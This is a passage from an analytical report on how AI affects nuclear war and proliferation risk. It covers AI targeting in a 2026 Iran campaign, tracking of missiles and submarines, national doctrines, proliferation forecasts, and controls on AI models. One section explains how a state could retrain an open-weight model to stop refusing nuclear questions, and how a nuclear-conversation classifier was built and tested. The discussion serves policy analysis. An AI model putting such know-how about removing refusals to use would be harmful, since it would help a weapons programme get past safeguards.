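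The Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an advocacy group, defends the February attack in its *Legal Position* (2026) as lawful pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. According to Iran Watch, Iran's representative at the Security Council rejected that argument, pointing out that his country had been negotiating at the time.

In April 2026 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued instead that the strikes were part of an armed conflict that had been going on since at least June 2025. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a hostile but detailed reply, points out that Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over and that Omani mediators had expected talks to continue the week after the attack. It also notes that Rubinstein's argument does not rely on an imminent Iranian attack. The administration's fullest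 legal defence therefore left out the step where an AI forecast would have been most useful, which is showing that an attack was imminent.

### What AI did in the Iran war

The US military used AI heavily, mainly to find and rank targets. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, Maven and Anthropic's Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was preparing for a possible strike. One source said this had turned weeks of planning into almost real-time decisions.

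The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, citing the Guardian, that the system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Those assessments apparently concern individual targets, not whether a country may go to war at all, which is a separate legal question.

Official sources confirm part of this. DefenseScoop reports that Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds but humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the systems. The government also disclosed in a June 2026 legal brief that xAI's Grok had been used in the strikes, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). In the brief, the government was defending gas turbines at a giant data centre, so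 it had a reason to stress how much the military needed the model.

The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that Israeli intelligence had used AI to sift data when selecting targets in Iran for the first campaign. Some commentators have suggested that software at the IAEA helped create the case against Iran, but this conflicts with Grossi's account of how the agency uses AI. No official source or major news organisation appears to have reported that an AI forecast prompted either campaign.

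AI may still have made the decision to attack easier. A president whose planners can quickly offer hundreds of targets has a more detailed and apparently more manageable option than one whose planners need several weeks. That would affect how the president judged the downsides of attacking, even if AI was not used to assess Iran's intentions.

### When waiting looks worse than attacking

A simple model shows why the cost matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers harm A. If it strikes first, it suffers harm F from whatever retaliation the rival can still manage, even if the rival was never going to attack. Striking first then means less expected harm to the government's own country when

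F < p × A, or p > F/A.

If a first strike would still bring 80 per cent of the harm of being attacked, the government should wait unless it is more than 80 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If striking first could destroy most of the rival's weapons and cut that harm to 20 per cent, a probability above 20 per cent would be enough to justify it. If the harm fell to 5 per cent, even the alarm in the earlier example, with its 8 per cent chance of being right, would be enough.

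The calculation is crude, and it is morally incomplete because it ignores everyone killed on the other side. It also assumes that waiting leads to no losses if no attack comes, though a frightened government may expect the danger to return. But it shows how two uses of AI could reinforce each other, since forecasting might raise p and better targeting might lower F.

A government can also badly misjudge F. O'Connor writes that after nearly nine months of war, Iran was still striking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Perry World House likewise says that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not succeeded so far. AI had increased the number of targets the military could strike, but that number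 was a poor measure of what the attack would achieve or what harm would follow.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Between nuclear powers, F depends mostly on how many of the enemy's nuclear weapons survive a first strike. An attack on those weapons is called counterforce, and the ability to retaliate after one is called a second-strike capability. As long as both sides have that capability, neither gains much by striking first.

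In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making nuclear weapons more vulnerable to attack. States protect their weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them or building many of them. Lieber and Press estimate that an American submarine-launched missile had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance by 2017, because missiles had become much more accurate. Better sensors and faster data processing also make hidden weapons, mainly missiles on trucks and in submarines, easier to find.

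AI could help with each stage of a search for mobile missiles. Software can scan satellite and radar images for vehicles that might be launchers, compare them with intercepted signals and predict where they will go next. Speed is especially valuable because launchers move. After 15 minutes, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain restrict where the truck can go, but faster analysis still leaves much less ground to search.

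In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, considers tracking mobile missiles and submarines one of the most destabilising uses of AI. A state that believes its rival can find its missiles and submarines may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate and feel more pressure to strike first in a crisis. Shanahan thinks the danger would be worse if governments also automated parts of their decision-making or launch procedures.

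The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) accepts that a successful counterforce strike is nearly impossible today, because an attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are and can't hit every silo in time. But it argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then build the systems needed for such a strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

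That would require a large lead that lasts for years and factories that can expand as quickly as software improves. The prediction also depends on countermeasures staying expensive for the weaker side, although some of the best ones are cheap.

### Decoys, seawater and the missile that gets away

A defender can hide launchers in tunnels, move them at night, build fake ones and limit radio use. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that governments could also use AI to confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts, which might leave an attacker less certain about where the weapons are.

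History gives some support to this view. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and related targets, but a later US Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a months-long contest in 2026 in which Iran tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. The Americans had far better technology and could search from above Iranian territory, which they would have much less freedom to do over Russia or China.

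Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater absorbs radio waves and light over short distances, so searchers rely mainly on sound. Modern submarines are quiet, the sea is noisy, and changes in temperature and salinity bend sound away from sensors. AI can pick out faint patterns that a human operator would miss, but it can't detect a sound that never reaches a sensor. States whose submarines are noisy or must pass through narrow straits have more to fear than states whose quiet submarines can hide in the open ocean.

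An attacker would also have to find every weapon. If it has a chance q of destroying each of n launchers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 20 survives | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 | 0.003% | 10 |
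| 95% | 36% | 1 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.1 |

If each attempt were independent, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would almost certainly leave some intact, with five surviving on average. Each surviving missile might destroy a city. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because one software fault or successful deception could save many launchers at once. Complete success would still be rare, but both it and disastrous failure would be somewhat more likely.

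Small arsenals are more vulnerable to a first strike. North Korea has more reason to worry about AI-assisted tracking than Russia, which has many more weapons and keeps some of them at sea. A leader convinced that nuclear war is coming anyway might also strike first even if a few enemy missiles would survive, because facing a few would be better than facing all of them.

For these reasons, AI seems unlikely to give anyone a reliable way to disarm a major nuclear power by the early 2030s. But a country that fears such a strike may react before the technology works, because it can't be sure what the other side's AI can find. It might disperse its missiles earlier in a crisis, let local commanders launch them, or plan to launch on warning of an attack. Each of these steps makes the weapons harder to destroy but also makes a mistaken launch more likely.

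### Doctrines that depend on seeing an attack coming

Some nuclear policies already rely heavily on judgements about an enemy's next move, most clearly North Korea's. A law it adopted in September 2022 allows nuclear use if the leadership judges that an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction has begun or is drawing near. The same applies to any attack, nuclear or not, on the leadership or the command of its nuclear forces. If an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike.

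South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but its conventional plans depend on a similar judgement. Under a strategy called Kill Chain, it would try to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if it saw clear signs of an imminent attack. Under a separate plan, it threatens the North Korean leadership with massive retaliation.

Under the two policies, each country could mistake the other's defensive moves for preparations to attack. If North Korea moves its launchers out of their bases, it may be preparing to fire them or trying to protect them from Kill Chain. South Korea may then put its own missile units on alert, which North Korea could read as preparation for an attack on its leaders. The economist Thomas Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. AI forecasts on both sides could speed it up, since each system would treat the other side's precautions as new evidence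 of a threat. North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles also need less visible preparation before launch, so South Korea would have to decide whether to strike earlier and on weaker evidence.

Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, depends less on prediction. It allows nuclear use if Russia receives reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for its territory or that of its allies. It also allows nuclear use in response to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border, or to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The first two conditions require detecting an attack already under way. AI could still influence what officers accept as reliable information or how large an attack looks.

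Russia's Iskander launchers also make this judgement harder for others, because they can fire either nuclear or conventional missiles. SIPRI warns that AI could increase the existing risks of mixing nuclear and conventional forces. For example, the United States might use AI to find Iskanders during a conventional war, and Russia might conclude that it was losing part of its nuclear deterrent. A cyberattack on a satellite that serves both kinds of force could give the same impression.

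Pakistan has not published a full doctrine, but it refuses to promise that it won't use nuclear weapons first. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general who then ran its nuclear planning organisation, described several situations in which Pakistan might use them, including if India conquered a large part of its territory or destroyed a large part of its land or air forces. Commanders who used an AI system to predict how a battle would develop might conclude that it was about to reach one of those thresholds.

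None of these countries has publicly tied its decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI forecast. Of the three nuclear policies, North Korea's law would most easily allow this, because it lets the leadership use nuclear weapons on its own judgement that an attack is near.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

AI Frontiers argues that people who fear AI could start a nuclear war misunderstand political leaders, who are unlikely to hand over the most important decision of their lives or follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. It also notes that the decision to attack Iran has not been linked to the usual worries about AI and nuclear weapons. The wars in Iraq and Iran both support this view, because leaders went to war despite serious disagreement about the intelligence and justified doing so without an AI forecast.

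But a leader can use a forecast to justify a strike without relying on it to make the decision. Bush and Trump both faced officials who doubted their claims, and each could have responded by citing a model that agreed with him. An AI forecast could also persuade a hesitant legislature or ally more easily than it persuades the leader. It's hard to know how much difference that would make, because both presidents acted without one.

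According to AI Frontiers, AI could make war more likely because many military planners now believe it favours the side that strikes first in conventional war. European leaders believed something similar about railways and fast-firing artillery before 1914, but those technologies turned out to help the defence. A government could therefore strike first because of what it believes AI can do in battle, even if it never consults a model about the enemy's intentions.

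Better information can also remove a reason to attack. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" because intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. AI could help analysts search such photographs and correct similar mistakes today. Shanahan, despite his concern about tracking, also lists better early warning and arms-control monitoring among the ways AI could make nuclear crises safer.

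Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. In 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. AI could still affect nuclear decisions indirectly. Shanahan worries that a leader might receive an assessment partly based on AI without knowing it.

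There is no public case of an AI forecast causing a country to change its nuclear posture. The Soviet VRYAN model comes closest, but historians dispute how much it mattered. Governments keep their threat assessments and alert decisions secret for decades, so a recent case could exist but still be secret. On the public evidence, AI has helped governments carry out attacks they had already chosen far more than it has convinced them that they needed to attack.

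## Could AI make more states want nuclear weapons?

The attacks on Iran may also have influenced governments that took no part in them. A country with a stronger rival might conclude that only a nuclear weapon would keep it safe, or that trying to build one would get it bombed. Allison and Herzog expect AI to make a bomb look feasible to some states that once found it too complex. Those states would still need a reason to want one.

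### Why AI might increase demand

A weaker state might want a bomb to offset a rival's AI-enabled conventional forces. If AI helps the rival find targets faster and build weapons more cheaply, the weaker state may decide that it would lose any conventional war and that only a nuclear threat could prevent one. Pakistan already relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's larger army.

This argument depends on the rival's advantage lasting at least as long as it takes to build a bomb. One reason to doubt that, from Perry World House, is that armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than AI improves. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that a lead in finding enemy forces may be brief, since AI can also help the enemy hide. But it expects such leads to be hard to measure, so a frightened government might start a nuclear programme in response to an advantage that had already disappeared.

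AI could also make American allies doubt that the United States would protect them. The American promise to defend South Korea, Japan and much of Europe deters enemies only if they believe the United States could and would retaliate. According to the Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines through narrow straits. If that looked likely to work, an ally might wonder whether the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend it.

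This would increase demand for nuclear weapons only if allies based their trust in American protection on technical judgements about submarines and had no other protector to turn to. AI could also reduce demand by making American protection look stronger, if the United States led in AI and Chinese or Russian forces became easier to find.

A state might also try to build nuclear weapons first because it fears that a rival's secret programme would go undetected. The first nuclear weapons programme began partly for this reason. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards a bomb, and the fear of losing that race drove much of the early American effort, although Germany never came close to building one. If governments came to believe that AI had made programmes easy to hide, more of them might overestimate a rival's progress and start programmes of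 their own. This argument assumes that they would respond by building a bomb rather than by pressing for inspections or seeking a stronger ally.

### Why AI might reduce it

Better detection could calm the same fear. Argentina and Brazil both had worrying nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities through a joint agency. AI that makes inspections more thorough could make such agreements easier to trust. This works only if both governments believe the results, and it does little for a state like South Korea, whose rival, North Korea, already has nuclear weapons.

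AI-enabled conventional forces could substitute for nuclear ones. A country that can reliably find and destroy an invader's forces has less need to threaten the invader's cities. But a rival neighbour may then feel outmatched and want a bomb, so the same conventional forces could reduce demand for nuclear weapons in one country and increase it in another.

Finally, AI could make a state more likely to be caught and attacked while it is still building a bomb. That should deter a government that expects its enemies to act on what they find. But Allison and Herzog point out that a sudden improvement in detection could make a state with a secret programme pause it, abandon it or rush to finish a bomb.

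A small calculation shows how these effects can offset each other. Let B be the security benefit of a finished bomb, C the cost of the programme, d the chance that an enemy discovers and destroys it first, and H the harm that the attack would do. A bomb is worth attempting when

(1 − d) × B > C + d × H, or d < (B − C) / (B + H).

Suppose that B is 10, C is 2 and H is 10, in arbitrary units. The state should try to build a bomb if it thinks the chance of being stopped is below 40 per cent. If a rival's new AI-enabled forces raise the benefit of a bomb (B) to 15, that limit rises to 52 per cent. But those forces would also do more damage (H) if they attacked the programme. If H rises to 20 as well, the limit falls to 37 per cent, slightly below the original 40. A rival's growing strength makes a bomb more desirable but also more dangerous to build, which is Debs and Monteiro's point about weak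 states.

### South Korea and Japan

Public support for a bomb is stronger in South Korea than in the other countries usually named as candidates. In a Gallup Korea survey of 1,001 adults in August 2026, 65 per cent wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent opposed this, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Among supporters of the conservative opposition, 78 per cent were in favour, compared with 60 per cent among supporters of the governing party.

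Fear of war explains only part of the support for a bomb. Of the people surveyed, 55 per cent saw no risk that North Korea would start a war, and 58 per cent of that group still wanted a bomb. Support among those who did see a risk must have been between about 70 and 85 per cent, depending on how the undecided answered. So even if an AI forecast convinced everyone that war was unlikely, a majority might still want a bomb.

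The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found even higher support for a South Korean bomb in February, a record 80 per cent. It also gives some evidence that doubts about the United States are not driving public opinion. Support rose by about four percentage points, while confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by ten, to 59 per cent. If people wanted a bomb mainly because they distrusted their ally, support should have fallen as confidence rose.

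Officials and experts may think differently. *Breaking Bad*, a survey of South Korean strategic elites, concluded that concerns about a nuclear South Korea are exaggerated. But 51 per cent of those who opposed a bomb said they would support one if the American commitment failed, for example because a future president withdrew US troops. Such a loss of trust could matter far more than the yearly changes in Asan's poll.

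Poll results also depend on whether the question mentions negative consequences. Support in the Asan poll fell from 80 to 63 per cent when the question mentioned international sanctions, and to 52 per cent when it mentioned a withdrawal of American forces. Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament* reports that support in a 2023 poll by the Korea Institute for National Unification fell from 60 per cent to 36 or 37 per cent once people had to consider sanctions.

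President Lee Jae-myung's government says it will stay within the NPT. But in November 2025, the United States agreed to support a process that could lead to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would leave South Korea much closer to a bomb if a later government wanted one. The country already has a conventional alternative in Kill Chain, its plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch. The public still wants a bomb, but Kill Chain may have made it easier for governments to resist that demand.

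Japan's latent capability is greater. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and has spent decades trying to open a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. In December 2025 Japanese media quoted an unnamed security official in the prime minister's office as saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government responded by reaffirming its policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Japan's debate over nuclear weapons is about China, North Korea and the reliability of the United States as an ally.

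Neither government has cited AI as a reason for considering or rejecting nuclear weapons. AI also doesn't appear in the results that Gallup Korea and Asan published.

### Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Saudi Arabia still plans to enrich uranium, and its crown prince has promised to match any Iranian bomb. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement. Two months earlier, Saudi Arabia had signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan, under which each country treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that the pact could extend his country's nuclear protection to Saudi Arabia, then backed away from the idea.

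The Saudi case fits the argument about a rival's hidden programme better than the other cases. If AI made Iran's nuclear work harder to detect, Saudi leaders would have to decide whether to wait for proof that Iran had a bomb. But the crown prince gave his warning in 2018, before current AI systems existed, and Saudi officials describe AI as an industry to invest in, not as a military reason to seek nuclear weapons.

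Turkey's best-known statement is older still. In September 2019, President Erdoğan said it was unacceptable for nuclear-armed states to forbid Turkey from having nuclear weapons, according to Wikiversity's *Forecasting nuclear proliferation* (2020). He was complaining about unequal treatment, which is closer to Sagan's account of status than to any argument about technology. Turkey is also a NATO member and has no enrichment plant. Russia is building Turkey's first nuclear power station and will supply the fuel.

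### Poland and the French offer

Poland has no power reactor yet and expects its first in the mid-2030s, so it would take a long time to build a bomb alone. But Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern options, including ones related to nuclear weapons. He cited Russia and the changing American role in Europe, and did not say that AI had made the American deterrent vulnerable.

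France now offers Poland and other European countries an alternative. In a speech at a submarine base on 2 March 2026 (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*), Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal, which analysts put at around 290 warheads. This is the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026). France will also stop publishing the size of its arsenal.

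Macron's policy of "dissuasion avancée", or forward deterrence, lets partners take part in French nuclear exercises and support them with conventional forces. France may also temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to partners' territory. Macron named eight countries that had agreed to take part: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. In return, he wants partners to help with missile warning, air defence and long-range conventional weapons.

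The partners get no say over French nuclear weapons. The president alone would decide when to use them and whether an attack on a partner threatened France's vital interests. Macron also refused to give a guarantee in the strict sense, arguing that a rigid promise would lower the threshold for nuclear use and make France more predictable to its enemies.

Macron presented the plan partly as a way to prevent proliferation, because Europeans who feel safer should be less tempted to build their own weapons. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also describes it as an attempt to discourage new national programmes, and cites Tusk's remarks as an example of the risk. *France Seeks to Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence in Europe* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, says the cooperation could strengthen deterrence by complementing American and NATO efforts.

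AI is not among the reasons given for the plan. Macron said the larger arsenal was needed because of better enemy defences, new regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries and the risks of proliferation. Catherine Vautrin, the French armed forces minister, points to closer cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China in her ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity*. Macron's closest reference to AI was a remark that nuclear power could supply the "voracious" needs of new technologies.

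Even so, part of the plan would help if AI made nuclear forces easier to find. Macron wants French aircraft to be able to spread out across Europe, which would make it harder for an enemy to destroy them all.

The offer may not satisfy a badly frightened ally. Poland would have to believe that a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw, and Europeans already doubt that an American president would take a similar risk for them. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, notes that earlier French attempts at a nuclear dialogue with European partners often produced little. Macron leaves office in 2027, and his successor could interpret France's vital interests more narrowly. The plan also tries to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons by expanding France's arsenal, which adds to the grievances of the NPT's non-nuclear members.

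### What governments learned from Iran

A common conclusion from the strikes on Iran is that nuclear weapons protect a state from attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran twice when it had no nuclear weapons, while nobody has tried to destroy North Korea's. North Korea's state news agency had already made a similar case in January 2016, when it argued that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had fallen because they gave up their nuclear programmes.

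Some Iranian politicians reason the same way. In 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. In September 2025, after the first strikes, about 70 members of parliament called for a bomb as a deterrent. Iran's government has long denied wanting a bomb. The public debate in Iran is about Israel and the United States, and officials have not cited AI-assisted targeting as a reason to build a bomb.

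The opposite conclusion is that trying to get a bomb invites attack. The American and Israeli governments wanted Iran, and presumably others, to conclude this. The strikes showed that they would bomb a state that came close to building a weapon. Any government with a powerful enemy must now assign higher values to d and H in the calculation above, and AI that helps the enemy find and hit more targets would raise both.

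These conclusions are compatible, because one concerns states that have a bomb and the other concerns states still building one. A leader who believes both might stay well away from the nuclear threshold, or try to cross it faster and more secretly than Iran did. AI would matter most in the second case, since it might shorten the dangerous period before the bomb is finished. But few countries could take that course. South Korea, Japan and Poland are American allies with much to lose from sanctions, and an attack on Iran is weak evidence of how Washington would treat them.

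Nuclear weapons also offer limited protection. Macron pointed out that missile salvos had recently hit nuclear-armed states, and India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion or an attempt to overthrow a government without deterring smaller attacks, so a bomb might not protect a state from an enemy's drones.

Many experts don't think the first round of strikes ended Iran's nuclear ambitions. Before the strikes, 72.8 per cent of respondents to the Atlantic Council's yearly survey expected Iran to have a bomb within ten years, according to Malay Mail's *A brightly glowing future?* (2025). Iran still came first in the next survey, in late 2025. The Arms Control Association's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* likewise named Iran the country most likely to leave the NPT or build a bomb in breach of it. Both judgements came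 before the much larger campaign of February 2026.

### Forecasts for the 2030s

The later survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), is the broadest recent forecast. It polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, about half of them American. Eighty-five per cent expected at least one new nuclear state by 2036, and they named nearly three countries each on average.

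Metaculus, which combines the probability estimates of volunteer forecasters, gave an 80 per cent chance in June 2026 of ten or more nuclear-armed states by 2035, based on about 60 forecasters. For 2030, it gave a 50 per cent chance that there would still be nine and a 33 per cent chance of ten. In November 2025, the forecast for the 2030 question, written by NathanpmYoung (2023), was 49 per cent for nine and 38 per cent for ten.

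The two sources agree on the main conclusion but differ sharply on which states would build nuclear weapons. The table compares the Atlantic Council's results, converted to shares of all respondents, with the forecasts in Metaculus' *Will these countries get a nuclear weapon before 2035?*. Those forecasts date from January 2025, before either campaign against Iran.

| Country | Experts who expect a bomb by 2036 | Metaculus probability before 2035 |
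|---|---|---|
| Iran | 56% | 70% |
| Saudi Arabia | 45% | 20% |
| South Korea | 40% | 6% |
| Turkey | 26% | 1% |
| Germany | 20% | 1% |
| Poland | 13% | 1% |

The first column counts people, so 40 per cent for South Korea doesn't mean a 40 per cent chance. The second column gives probabilities, which suggest that the site's overall forecast is mostly about Iran. If the countries' decisions were independent, the January 2025 figures, including small chances for Ukraine and Finland, would give a 79 per cent chance of at least one new nuclear state. Without Iran, the chance would be 31 per cent. The decisions aren't independent, since a Saudi bomb is more likely if Iran gets one, but Iran still clearly contributes most to the total.

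Aylward and colleagues also found that 58 per cent of their respondents expected AI to match human abilities at any task by 2036. When discussing the prediction of new nuclear states, the researchers cite regional threats and doubts about American protection, but they don't connect it to the prediction about AI.

History suggests a lower number. If new nuclear states appear at an average rate r per year, the chance of at least one in the eight and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2035 is

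1 − e^(−8.5r).

| Period used to estimate r | New nuclear states | Chance of at least one by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–2026 | 10 | 65% |
| 1970–2026 | 4 | 45% |
| 1990–2026 | 1 | 21% |

The ten include South Africa, and the table counts Pakistan from the late 1980s, when it could already build a bomb. North Korea is the only new nuclear state since 1990. These rates don't reflect anything known about Iran today, so a forecast above them may be reasonable. But someone who believes the 80 per cent figure should be able to explain why the next decade will be so different from the past three.

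Earlier warnings that nuclear weapons would spread rapidly have mostly been wrong. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had carried out a test the year before. In 2004 a United Nations panel warned of a possible "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested a bomb two years later, but neither South Korea nor Japan followed.

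More recently, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033* reported that 68 per cent of respondents expected Iran to have a bomb by 2033, and that those who expected nuclear weapons to spread predicted 1.6 new nuclear states on average. That deadline is still years away. The publication also cites the analyst Matthew Kroenig, who thought Iran was highly likely to get a bomb as soon as the coming year, but Iran did not get one in that time.

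Some of these warnings may have helped to prevent what they predicted. Kennedy's warning applied only if diplomacy failed, and governments negotiated the NPT five years later. Forecasters have also underestimated how soon a state would get the bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

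## Which controls could limit the spread?

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by monitoring fissile material and by protecting allies that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. AI creates more things to control, including the models themselves and the forecasts leaders read. Companies designed most existing controls on AI models to stop individuals and small groups, and these controls work much less well against a government.

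### Filters and government testing

An AI company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or run a second system that monitors conversations for signs of misuse. These safeguards mostly affect weaponisation and production planning, because those are the parts of a programme where a state would want a model's advice.

The best-documented nuclear example is a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and announced it in August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic or see the conversations of Anthropic's users. To work around this, Anthropic says, NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share outside government. Anthropic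 built the classifier from the list and tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked the labels.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2 per cent, so nearly three quarters of the prompts must have been concerning and only about 80 harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless prompts could still get all 80 right. Most people who discuss nuclear matters with a chatbot are presumably students, engineers or people following the news. If one such conversation in a thousand were concerning, and the classifier wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of the others, about nine flags in ten would be false.

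When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. The company said it would share its method with other developers, but they don't have to use it.

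Government testing is also largely voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and that President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies that October to test AI in classified settings. Such tests can find a problem before release, but they cover only developers that cooperate, and a government with a secret weapons programme can use a model from one that doesn't.

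### Models that anyone can download

Filters work on a closed model because the company runs it on its own computers and can cut off a user. But a state can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outsider sees its questions, and retrain the model to stop refusing them.

It would lose little capability by doing so. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of general ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

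Other estimates of open models' lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap may be nearly eight months, almost twice what public tests show. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, cautions that standard tests run models in a simpler setup than the one their developers trained them to use. None of these estimates measures skill at nuclear work.

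Even eight months is short compared with a weapons programme. In the earlier time-budget example, AI cut 27 months from a ten-year programme. If the state had to wait four months for an open-weight model of the same quality, it would still save 23 months, and if it had to wait eight, it would save 19. It could also start building its plants while it waited.

Removing hazardous material from the training data is a more durable safeguard because downloaded copies of the model then lack it too. The Frontier Model Forum lists this option but says its effectiveness is still an open research question. A small group might find it hard to restore the missing knowledge, but a state could retrain the model on its own scientists' documents, and the most valuable weapons data was never public.

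Filters on closed models still have some value against a state. They may delay its access to a new ability by a few months, and they could alert a foreign company to the programme if a careless engineer asks a commercial chatbot a revealing question.

### Secrecy law and export controls

Secrecy law protects the data that would be most useful for training a weapons model. The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design and the production of fissile material as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A model could therefore, in principle, generate information that its developer has no legal right to know. The law also helps explain why Anthropic needs the NNSA to judge its model's answers.

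The law is much weaker once information has become public. In 1979 the US government won a temporary court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. American law also doesn't bind developers in most other countries, although other nuclear powers have their own secrecy laws.

Controls on plant data affect the production of fissile material. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to restrict exports of nuclear technical data as well as equipment. In the United States, companies need the Energy Department's approval to share sensitive nuclear technology with many countries. Such rules could keep a newcomer from training industrial software on a working plant's records, but they can't stop a state that already has a plant from using its own. Data can also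 be stolen, as when A.Q. Khan took centrifuge plans.

Export controls also don't cover information that regulators have published. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on discussions between AI developers and nuclear security experts. The experts worried most that a model could combine scattered public documents about nuclear sites and draw conclusions that few people could reach by hand. They were thinking of theft and sabotage, not state programmes, but in both cases regulators could check what a new document would reveal when combined with those already public before releasing it.

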